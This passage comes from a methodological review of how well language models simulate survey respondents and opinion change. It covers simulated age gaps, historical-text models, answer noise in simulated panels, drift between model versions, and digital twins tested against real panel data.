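Some researchers give a birth decade instead, as in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025). If these personas also lack a survey year, their answers will stay the same for life, and all change will come from younger generations replacing older ones. Stating both the age and the survey year avoids both problems, because together they fix the year of birth to within a year. The model still has to use the date properly, however. *Accurate in space, unreliable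 in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) named both the country and the year, but the four recent models it tested captured only part of the measured change in values.

### Simulated age gaps in loneliness and personality

At a minimum, the model must reproduce the differences between age groups at one date. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, tested this with a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Loneliness is an experience rather than an opinion, but it is a good test because the survey results contradict the common stereotype that older people are lonelier. In all four countries, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than those aged 65 or over.

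The survey asked how often people lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated, and the answers add up to a score from 3 to 9. Li and colleagues told three models to answer as one adult of a given age group and country in late 2022. They used three wordings of the prompt and collected 50 answers for each combination. Separately, they asked the same models to estimate the whole distribution of scores for each group. The table shows the average score of the older group minus that of the younger group.

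| | France | Italy | Poland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | −1.00 | −0.89 | −1.10 | −1.30 |
| Mistral Small 4, as a respondent | +0.93 | +1.23 | +1.37 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, as a respondent | −0.23 | +0.65 | +0.39 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, as a respondent | −0.93 | −0.86 | −0.63 | −0.74 |
| Mistral Small 4, direct estimate | −0.08 | +0.05 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct estimate | −0.95 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.69 |
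| DeepSeek V4 Flash, direct estimate | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.23 |

When simulating respondents, Mistral portrayed older people as lonelier than young people in every country, and Terra did so in two. Both models overstated loneliness among the old by 0.6 to 2 points but were usually more accurate for the young. This pattern fits the stereotype of lonely old age, though the study can't establish that the models relied on it. Telling Mistral the respondent's age made its group averages less accurate in all four countries.

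DeepSeek got the direction of the age difference right everywhere, but partly by luck. In France, it put the young at 4.34 instead of 5.05 and the old at 3.40 instead of 4.06. Both estimates were too low by similar amounts, so the gap between them was nearly right. Some of its simulated older groups also produced too few valid answers for Li and colleagues to calculate the uncertainty.

Terra was much more accurate when it estimated the distribution of answers directly than when it role-played respondents. In Italy, its role-play reversed the age gap, while its direct estimate came within 0.04 points of the actual gap. The model evidently had useful information about the age gap that it didn't apply when playing an individual. It may have learned this from the survey's results, which were published before the test. In Sweden, the gap in its role-play ranged from −1.70 to +0.90 depending on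 the wording of the prompt.

These differences are from a single date, so they don't show whether loneliness falls as people age or whether today's young will stay lonelier. If the young do stay lonelier, average loneliness will rise as they replace the old. A simulation based on Mistral's answers for Italy would instead show the average falling.

In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a DeepSeek model play personas across the whole range of adult ages and answer a 120-item personality questionnaire. They plotted average scores by age for extraversion, openness, agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, then measured how far these curves were from human ones, using 600 personas for each of four methods.

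| Personas | Distance from human curves, all traits | Distance for extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts expanded by the model | 70.25 | 21.05 |
| The same personas, told not to idealise themselves | 63.45 | 24.39 |
| Long life stories written by the model | 51.21 | 30.80 |
| Literary characters created by human authors | 23.75 | 13.77 |

With the first method, extraversion and openness fell too steeply with age. Agreeableness and conscientiousness were too high, while neuroticism was too low and hardly varied with age.

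Bai and colleagues conclude that more detailed and realistic personas make the simulated population more human. The overall distances fit that claim, but the match on extraversion got worse with each of the first two changes and improved only with the literary characters. The distance combines errors in the height of a curve with errors in its shape, so a model could improve its score by lowering everyone's agreeableness without getting any better at age differences. Oddly, the best match came from literary characters, who are not a sample of any real population and have no survey year.

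No published study appears to have run an age-period-cohort analysis on simulated respondents. A useful test wouldn't need to separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year, which is difficult because any two of them determine the third. Researchers could simulate answers for every combination of age and survey year and compare them with the results of a long-running survey. Tracking people born at the same time across survey years would show whether simulated generations change as real ones did.

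### Models trained only on old texts

That test needs decades of surveys. Kim and Lee's backcasting also depends on real answers from the year in question, so it can't go further back than the survey does. For earlier periods, researchers have used what people wrote.

In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed training language models only on texts from the past and using them as simulated participants in place of people psychologists can no longer study. Researchers could ask a series of models with successively later training cutoffs the same question, much as they ask a new sample of people in each wave of a repeated cross-sectional survey. ProgressGym, an AI alignment project, uses models trained on text from successive centuries to study how values change.

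Telling a modern model what year it is would be much cheaper than training one on period text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested prompting by asking GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A separate model then estimated when each continuation was written. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions of dates, GPT-4o scored 0.310 after seeing one period passage and 0.350 after seeing twenty, so more examples did not help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

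Extra training on about two thousand period passages lowered the score of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller modern model, to 0.002, but that showed only that the style was right. The researchers therefore chose passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as beriberi, which many then blamed on a fungus rather than a poor diet. They trained GPT-4o-mini on some of these passages and had it answer questions about others. Expert readers saw four answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a real period source.

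| Source of the answer | How often readers picked it |
|---|---|
| Real text from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini with extra training | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

The extra training helped a lot, but readers still picked the real text almost twice as often as the generated text. In principle, training from scratch avoids the problem of later knowledge, and several groups have now done it on a larger scale.

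| Model | Cutoff | Size in parameters | Training text in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 0.8 billion | 26.5 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B family | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Even these models contain some later information. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested their model, TypewriterLM, on historical events. It had some knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which they traced to library records that dated a long-running publication by its first volume. Talkie-1930 could name the US president of 1936. Such leaks appeared for under 1% of the events after each model's cutoff. But the models also knew little about events before their cutoffs. By the strictest standard, the best version of TypewriterLM correctly recalled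 6.2% of these earlier events and Talkie-1930 recalled 34.5%.

Leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts, and they matter more for studying opinion. One possible source is the training that teaches a model to answer questions. Old books contain few examples suitable for this training, so developers often use modern models to write or grade new ones. Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern attitudes out by building TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in the historical source passages.

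A training cutoff also differs from a survey date. TypewriterLM's training text runs from 1700 to 1913, and most of it comes from the nineteenth century. Many of the writers were dead by 1913, so the model mixes generations that were never alive together. Models with successively later cutoffs would share most of their training text, which would probably make opinion look more stable than it was.

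### How well models represent the past

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a date and often a type of author. For example, one asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have judged the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to the rise of Western education in India. The real historian credited Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 British colonial report that credited Macaulay.

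In one version of the test, models write their own answers, and another language model compares them with real answers and wrong ones. The scores below are out of 100. On the hardest writing questions, real answers from the period average 90.

| | Filling in missing text | Writing as a particular author or character | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
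| GPT-5.4, given the wrong context | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |
| Talkie-1930, trained for conversation | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |

Modern models prompted to imitate past eras have improved a lot since the 2025 experiments. GPT-4o's answers seemed about 79 years too recent on average, while GPT-6-Astra's were off by only four. GPT-5.4 did worse when the researchers swapped the dates and authors between questions, which shows that it was using that information. But even the best models tend to exaggerate how different the past was. For example, they use "thee" and "thou" for periods when people no longer did, and they make female characters too pious. Simulated surveys exaggerate differences between groups in a similar way. Exaggerating the past could make a simulated change in attitudes look larger than the real one.

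The other version compares the probability a model assigns to the real answer with the probabilities it assigns to the wrong ones. Talkie-1930 did best on this version, though it chose the right answer on only 24.9% of writing questions. Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, scored 8.8%, largely because it assigned higher probability to modern prose than to authentic period prose.

Underwood and colleagues suggest taking pieces of advice from a 1910 book on manners and measuring how the probability a model assigns to each one changes with the date. This is closer to what a study of opinion change needs, but none of the models they tested was good enough to support it. Writing one convincing answer for 1884 is a different task, since it shows that someone might have held a view but not how many people did.

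### Whose opinions survive in print

The main objection would apply even to a perfect model of old texts. Poibeau (2026) argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that these models represent surviving texts, which depend on who could read and write, what kinds of writing people published and what libraries kept. He distinguishes claims about texts, public discourse and whole populations, and argues that historical models do not simulate past populations.

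Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library collections, which shows how narrow the sources can be. Chronologic has a similar limitation. Its creators searched for underrepresented authors, including women and a formerly enslaved man, but they acknowledge that published writing mostly reflects elite experience. A high score on Chronologic therefore wouldn't show that a model could answer for people picked at random from the street in 1850.

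Opinion change is also hard to measure because the people who get published change over time. If a 1930 model is more favourable to women's employment than a 1913 model, people may have changed their minds, or publishers may have printed more books by women. A survey can separate these explanations by comparing people with the same characteristics, but a model trained on many books usually can't, because nobody has consistently recorded the authors' characteristics.

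In an interview with Scientific American, Varnum replied to the general objection. He suggested giving the models extra training or weighting their answers to correct for the bias, then checking the results against other historical evidence. He agreed that modern models have the same problem, though he called it a real challenge for historical ones.

Weighting can help if a group left some writing and historians know roughly how large the group was, but it can't recover the opinions of people who left no texts. Researchers studying current opinion can also check their weights against surveys, which nobody can do for 1850. The best period for such a check is probably just after regular national polling began in the United States in the mid-1930s. The Ranke models have cutoffs as late as 1946, so researchers could in principle give them the pollsters' questions and compare their answers with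 the ones people gave at the time.

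## False change when a simulated person is asked twice

Unlike trends and generational differences, which concern groups, gross change concerns individuals, and individuals are not perfectly consistent. Someone who picked 5 on a seven-point scale last week may pick 4 today without having reconsidered anything. Simulated people can also be inconsistent because language models usually generate text partly at random. A simulated panel can therefore show many changed answers even when nothing has happened between the two waves.

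### Real change plus noise

Classical test theory, which Suchecki and Florès apply to synthetic respondents, treats an observed answer X as a true score T plus an error E. The difference between two answers is then

X₂ − X₁ = (T₂ − T₁) + (E₂ − E₁)

If the errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, and equally large on both occasions, the variance of the observed change is

Var(X₂ − X₁) = Var(T₂ − T₁) + 2 × Var(E)

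The error variance counts twice because both answers contain an error. Across a large sample, errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, so this noise barely affects net change. But it inflates gross change, because every error that moves an answer looks like a person changing their mind.

Researchers usually measure this problem with test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's answers to a question asked twice within a short time. If nobody's true score (T) has changed, the correlation equals Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(E)], where E is random error, and the variance of the apparent change is 2 × (1 − reliability) × Var(X), where X is the observed answer. The variance of the apparent change is therefore 0.6 times the variance of the answers when reliability is 0.7, and 1.3 times when it is 0.35.

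The model's probabilities determine how often a simulated person's answer changes by chance. Suppose a model given a persona answers "support" with probability p and "oppose" otherwise, and each answer is an independent draw. The two answers differ if they are "support" then "oppose", or the reverse. Each order has probability p(1 − p), so the total probability is 2p(1 − p).

| Probability of "support" | Chance that two answers disagree |
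|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 48% |
| 0.90 | 18% |
| 0.96 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 2% |

Even a persona that expresses support 90% of the time will give different answers almost one time in five when asked twice. Among a thousand such personas, about 900 would express support in each wave, but about 180 would appear to switch, 90 in each direction.

The underlying mistake is treating differences between people as uncertainty within one person. If 90% of the people who fit a description support a policy and 10% don't, all of them may still hold firm views and give the same answer when asked again. Sampling a new answer for the second survey wave in effect replaces the original person with someone else who fits the same description.

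More survey waves can reveal false change. Independently drawn answers differ just as often between waves ten days apart as between waves ten years apart, whereas real changes of mind normally accumulate.

The formula also implies that the most evenly divided personas will be the least stable. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) reports something similar for simulated students with ADHD, whose answers and behaviour were least consistent when their symptoms were moderate. The study was not about opinions, but the result matters for them too, because many real people are somewhere in the middle.

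### Personas that never change

A persona with p equal to 0 or 1 has no noise, but it is not realistic either. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 experiment by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu in which GPT-3.5 gave the same or nearly the same answer every time to several nuanced social science questions. A panel of such personas reproduces the no-change baseline until the researcher changes the prompt, and then personas with the same description are likely to change their answers together.

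A simulation should therefore be as reliable as people are, not perfectly reliable. Human inconsistency also limits how well anyone can predict a person's later answers, so some studies divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency.

### A ten-day retest

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* compares how consistently simulated and real people answer the same questions. The real people were 622 Americans recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They answered 14 seven-point questions on climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most answered them again ten days later. They were the control group in an experiment testing opinion pieces, so they had not read the pieces.

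For the simulated people, the study calculates reliability from the model's probabilities, without drawing any answers:

reliability = Var(m) / [Var(m) + average v]

Here m is a persona's average answer to a question over infinitely many repetitions, and v is the variance of its answers around that average. The study then divides the result by the human correlation between the two waves, so a score of 1 means the personas are as reliable as people. Some people may really have changed their minds in the ten days between waves, so this benchmark slightly understates how consistently people answer.

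Seven common types of persona, run on Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B, were only 33% to 59% as reliable as humans. Humans gave two answers on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases, while the simulated people did so in 14.9% to 18.1%, about twice as often. These personas had already been adjusted using a criterion that penalised unreliability.

The comparison understates the problem in one respect. Some of the people who switched answers had probably changed their minds, but all the simulated switches were noise, because the model drew both answers from the same probabilities.

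### Variety at the price of stability

Some of this noise comes from attempts to fix a different fault, which is that simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues are too strongly correlated. Across three model families and three US surveys, the study found these correlations to be 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as among real people.

A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random. At temperature T, each probability is raised to the power 1/T and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 turns a 90–10 split into 75–25. The simulated public looks more varied, and because the added randomness is unrelated to party, its opinions look less rigidly partisan. But the chance that a persona contradicts itself when asked twice rises from 18% to 37.5%. A single survey can't reveal these contradictions, because each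 person answers only once.

The table shows the trade-off. Correlation error is the distance between the simulated and human correlations among the 14 questions, so lower is better. Reliability is relative to people's. All the simulated rows use corrections that match the human percentages within each party.

| | Correlation error, Qwen | Reliability, Qwen | Correlation error, Gemma | Reliability, Gemma |
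|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Demographic personas | 1.65 | 0.52 | 2.64 | 0.98 |
| The same, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 2.51 | 0.90 |
| The same, sharpened | 2.54 | 0.94 | 2.71 | 1.07 |
| Latent-predisposition personas | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.84 | 1.24 |

Sharpening is the opposite of raising the temperature. It makes likely answers even more likely, which makes repeated answers consistent again on Qwen but pushes simulated people back towards their party's typical views.

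The study instead gives personas lasting differences from one another. Each persona has a level of political engagement, priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and views on particular issues that differ from its party's. A strong Democrat might be somewhat more conservative than most Democrats on climate policy but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. Less engaged personas differ from their party more often. The study draws these traits at random once per persona and keeps them for both waves. It then sharpens the answers, turning a 60–40 split into about 94–6.

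On Qwen, these personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human 8.1%, and their correlations were much more realistic than those of sharpened demographic personas. Longer prompts alone did not explain the gain, because adding hobbies and daily routines instead gave a correlation error of 2.10. The new personas also stayed stable when the questions were reworded, keeping 83% of human reliability, compared with 32% to 44% for the standard ones.

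With Google's Gemma 4, plain demographic personas were already about as reliable as people, so low reliability is not a general property of prompted personas. But their answers were still far too correlated across issues. Reliability is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between personas, so exaggerating the differences between Democrats and Republicans raises it, just as reducing noise does. Using latent traits and the sharpening chosen for Qwen made Gemma's personas far too rigid, and they switched sides in only 0.4% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was also at least as reliable as people with every type of persona.

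The correlations are still less accurate than those from a second human sample, and the traits help only on issues that the prompt names. The traits are also random, so a persona's departures from its party don't match those of the real respondent it represents. Most importantly for studies of change, the method doesn't model how people change their minds. Its switching rate of 7.4% is similar to the human rate but consists entirely of noise, and the study explicitly excludes modelling real change from its scope.

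### Why another audit found high reliability

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, audited 37 language models with the methods psychologists use to check questionnaires. Thirty-one of the models completed a 68-question survey about work 20 times for each of 30 profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that lies between people rather than between one person's repeated answers. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 with a median of 0.87, and 23 of the 31 models scored at least 0.78, the human benchmark.

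This seems to contradict the results on Qwen, but the measures differ. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated reliability for scores that average several questions, and averaging removes noise. If k questions measure the same thing with independent errors, and each has reliability r, their average has reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

In the ten-day retest, human correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 depending on strength of partisanship, so Qwen's demographic personas had a reliability of roughly 0.35 on a single question. Averaging six such questions would raise the reliability to 0.76, almost the human benchmark in the audit. Two sets of averages can agree well even when many individual answers change.

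The benchmarks differ too. The ten-day study compared models with people who answered the same questions, whereas the audit compared them with a pooled figure from published retests of other people. The audit also had models write out all 68 answers together, mostly at a temperature of 0.7, while the study of Qwen used separate probabilities for each question. Qwen's instability may come as much from how researchers obtained its answers as from the model.

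Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call high reliability "necessary but not sufficient". A lookup table that always gives the same answer for the same demographics would be perfectly reliable, whether or not its answers matched people's. In their audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most reliable models, at 0.93, but its simulated employees had the lowest overall similarity to the human sample of any model.

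Whether a simulated person appears to change also depends on what researchers count as an answer. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that simulated people described themselves consistently throughout long conversations, but observers saw the personas' traits fade from what they wrote, a drift that a repeated questionnaire would have missed.

### One answer is not a random draw

The 2p(1 − p) calculation assumes that each call to the model is a random draw from a sensible distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show that this assumption often fails for models trained to follow instructions. They told GPT-4o to produce answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it produced A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the correct 70–30 split.

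The same happened with survey questions. Jang and colleagues asked each of five personas the same 20 questions 50 times. In 57% of the persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. As in the tests by Chen and colleagues, asking for percentages across the whole population was more accurate than having the model answer as personas. GPT-4o's error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 with percentages and 0.46 with personas.

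Raising the temperature can't fix this. In some tests, the model favoured one answer so heavily that recovering a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the maximum allowed was 2. The problem seems to come largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo 2, an open model with published intermediate versions, the error grew at each stage of that training, from 0.236 to 0.442.

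Jang and colleagues reduced the survey error from 0.46 to 0.36 by randomly varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This is useful for a single survey, but in a panel it would create false change, because the same simulated person could get a different version of the prompt at each wave and answer differently for that reason alone. Researchers could instead give each persona the same version at every wave, although any differences this caused between people would be arbitrary.

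Asking for percentages avoids the problem but gives up individuals altogether, so it can show only net change.

### When the model itself changes

A simulated panel's answers can also change because the company behind the model has altered the model. Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same personas and prompt in April, June and July 2023, asking how warmly each person felt towards various social and political groups on a scale from 0 to 100. The June answers were close to those from April. OpenAI updated the model in late June, and in July the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. Anyone treating the runs as waves of a panel would have concluded that Americans' feelings towards one another had become less extreme in three months.

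The problem remains even though those models are no longer in use. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which a provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, in which the provider puts a different model under the same name. The user sees no change of name in either case. Even a fixed identifier may not guarantee stable behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) documents changed behaviour in a Claude model that Anthropic describes as a fixed snapshot. One of the biases it measured halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the change.

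Replacing one model version with another can have much larger effects. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same academic papers. With one prompt, version 4.6 recommended accepting 95% of them and version 5.5 only 21%. Changing the prompt or the software around the model moved either version's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the versions was always at least 43 points. Reviewing papers is not the same as answering a survey, but if switching versions lowered support this much in a simulated survey, it would look like a large change in public opinion.

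Newer model versions do not reliably simulate survey respondents better. In a follow-up to their audit, *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines on the same employee survey. The newest release matched the human sample less well than an earlier one in five lines, by more than sampling noise could explain. It did not match better by that margin in any line.

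To recognise such shifts, researchers need to know how much one version's answers vary when the version stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that few studies measure this, though one comparison from 2023 found that the same version contradicted itself in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated answers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots rate the same items every day. Ratings from consecutive days differed more than two ratings from the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for presidential actions. This was probably because the items came in a new order each day, since one more day of news could hardly affect judgements of actions taken months or years earlier. After 25 days, several models had drifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points, still less than the differences between models.

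Researchers can run every wave of a simulated panel in the same week, instead of waiting between waves as they would with people. They can change only the date or events in the prompt, and repeat the first wave unchanged to measure the noise. Companies that publish simulated opinion every month can't generate next month's wave in advance, but when a model changes, they can rerun the previous month's questions on the new version. Any difference between the two runs beyond the usual noise is due to the new model rather than a change in public opinion.

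## Predicting the later answers of real panel members

Real panels, like simulated ones, contain a lot of apparent opinion change that doesn't last. Between 2006 and 2014, the GSS interviewed three groups of American adults three times each, at two-year intervals. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used 183 questions from these interviews to test whether people who change an answer stick with the new one.

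### How much real people change

Kiley and Vaisey compare two models of how a person answers the same question over time. In the active updating model, people start from their previous position, and new experiences move them from there:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here yₜ is the answer in wave t and vₜ is the effect of anything new. A change lasts until something else changes the person's mind. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency U, formed before the survey began, and every answer is a temporary departure from it:

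yₜ = U + vₜ

The two models make different predictions about wave 3. Under active updating, the best guess is the wave 2 answer, and wave 1 adds nothing. Under settled dispositions, the best guess is the average of the two earlier answers, because both are equally good indications of U. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimate

E(y₃) = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

where β measures how predictable the answers are and φ is the weight on the more recent one. A φ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and a φ closer to 1 is a sign of lasting change.

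For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 showed no evidence of updating. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three waves, 257 switched answers between the first and second. If all those switches were errors or passing moods, about 129 of these people would give their new answer again in wave 3, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

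That figure is probably a little low, because the 129 include some people who changed permanently. If x people changed permanently and half of the other switchers repeated their new answer by chance, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147. This gives x = 37, or 1.6% of the sample, which still means that about six out of seven switches were temporary.

Kiley and Vaisey measured lasting change in less than 1% of the sample on most questions and never in more than 5%. The exceptions included all six questions on gay rights, an issue on which political leaders were changing their positions at the time. Support for legal marijuana also rose in those years, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones. On some questions, such as whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, only those aged 30 or under showed any updating. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ, but people were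 judging a different administration after the president changed between the 2008 and 2010 waves.

The method would miss a shift that moved everyone equally, because α absorbs it. Four years is also a short time. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, uses six long-running panels and argues that early experience has lasting effects but people can still change later, for example after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and finds that change within individuals is common but generally small. These findings are consistent if many people change their views slightly and few change them enough to switch sides.

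A persona that draws a new answer from fixed probabilities in every wave is itself a settled dispositions model. If it answers "yes" with probability p, it switches between the first two waves with probability 2p(1 − p), and it switches and then repeats the new answer with probability p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p) = p(1 − p). Half of the simulated switchers will therefore keep their new answer in wave 3, whatever the value of p, compared with 57% of the real switchers on the abortion question. With the right amount of noise, such a simulation would look realistic on most questions, but it would include no one who had really changed their mind.

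If people have settled dispositions, the no-change baseline should also be stronger. Researchers who have several earlier answers from the same person should use the average as the baseline, because it will usually predict the next answer better than the latest one alone.

### Building a digital twin and scoring it

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset for building digital twins. For the dataset, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three waves in early 2025, on subjects including their personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money. Toubia and colleagues set aside each person's answers to 88 questions from 16 classic experiments on human judgement and a study of product prices. They combined each person's remaining questions and answers into one long text, gave it to GPT-4.1-mini, and asked the model to answer the 88 questions as that person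 would.

For a yes/no question, accuracy is 1 if the twin's answer matches the person's and 0 if it doesn't. For a numerical question,

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of possible answers

so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

People don't answer consistently, so a fourth wave repeated the 88 questions two to four weeks after people first answered them. Normalised accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. Joon Sung Park and colleagues also use this measure for agents built from interviews.

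| Prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 59.2% | 72% |
| Digital twin | 71.7% | 88% |
| The person's own answer from another wave | 81.7% | 100% |

The twins scored 88%, but random guessing scores 72%, partly because a guess on a numerical scale is rarely as wrong as it could be. The twins closed 56% of the gap between guessing and human consistency.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A twin that always answers "yes" will be right 80% of the time, which is a normalised accuracy of 0.8 / 0.68 = 118%. A good estimate of a person's usual position can predict their next answer better than a single earlier answer, which is noisy.

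### Why a high score need not involve any change

Toubia and colleagues' twins predicted answers from the same three waves that supplied their personas. They therefore predicted opinions rather than changes in opinion, and their personas contained no earlier answer to the same question. The dataset's only later answers are from wave 4, which the study used to measure how consistent people's answers were.

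That human benchmark is also the no-change baseline. Repeating everyone's earlier answers would predict wave 4 with 81.7% accuracy, ten points higher than the twins' accuracy on the earlier waves. A twin could therefore reach a normalised accuracy of 100% without predicting that anyone would change their answers.

The baseline of repeating each person's first answer can still be very accurate over longer periods. On the GSS abortion question, it would have been right for 2,002 of 2,259 people (88.6%) two years later. Also predicting every lasting change correctly would have raised accuracy to only 89.4% if 18 people had changed for good, or 90.3% if 37 had. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a simulation predicts lasting change.

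High accuracy can also come from knowing how people in general answer. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes an evaluation by Peng and colleagues, who ran 19 further studies using the Twin-2K-500 data. Twins with full personas were 74.8% accurate, twins with only 14 demographic facts 74.6%, and a model with an empty persona 73.4%. Across people, the full twins' answers had a correlation of only about 0.20 with the real ones, averaged over outcomes. The hundreds of earlier answers in the full personas helped little in telling people apart, so these twins would be a weak starting point for predicting whose opinions will change.

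Other models have the same problem. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with six models. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. For about half of the tasks, the correlations were no higher than random answers could produce.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results with the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years. They built twins of 500 members and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59. Giving the models a person's past answers directly worked better than giving them a written summary. But these scores, too, measure how well the twins predict levels of opinion, and twins can rank people correctly in two waves and still miss every change from one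 wave to the next.

### Later answers in the Dutch LISS panel

A stricter test is to predict answers that people gave after the latest information in their persona. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, did this with LISS, a panel of Dutch households. LISS has core surveys, which repeat the same questions on subjects such as health, work and politics, and one-off surveys on particular topics. Jia and colleagues ran two tests with 500 people each. In one, personas built from one-off surveys from before 2023 predicted answers to the 2023 core surveys. In the other, personas built from each person's latest core answers before 2023 predicted answers to one-off surveys from 2023 and 2024.

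The simplest personas had 34 background facts, such as age, income bracket and household composition. A second type added a profile of up to 1,500 words, which GPT-5.4 wrote from the person's earlier answers. Two more types also included the earlier answers most relevant to the questions being asked, selected by shared words or by similar meaning.

For comparison, Jia and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 each question 500 times without giving it information about any person. The table shows how often its answers exactly matched real ones and the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers, where lower is better.

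| Information given to GPT-5.4 | Core surveys, exact matches | Core surveys, distance | One-off surveys, exact matches | One-off surveys, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 | 44.5% | 0.537 |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 | 44.6% | 0.416 |
| Background and profile | 52.1% | 0.338 | 45.5% | 0.407 |
| Also earlier answers with shared words | 52.9% | 0.315 | 45.1% | 0.394 |
| Also earlier answers with similar meaning | 53.1% | 0.306 | 45.2% | 0.399 |

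The personas made the simulated population much more realistic but barely improved predictions for individuals. On the one-off surveys, the best of them did one percentage point better than a model given no information about the person. Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted at most 53.6% of answers exactly on the core surveys and 46.7% on the others, slightly better than GPT-5.4. When Jia and colleagues grouped people by similar patterns of answers, the groups among the personas had little in common with those among the real people.

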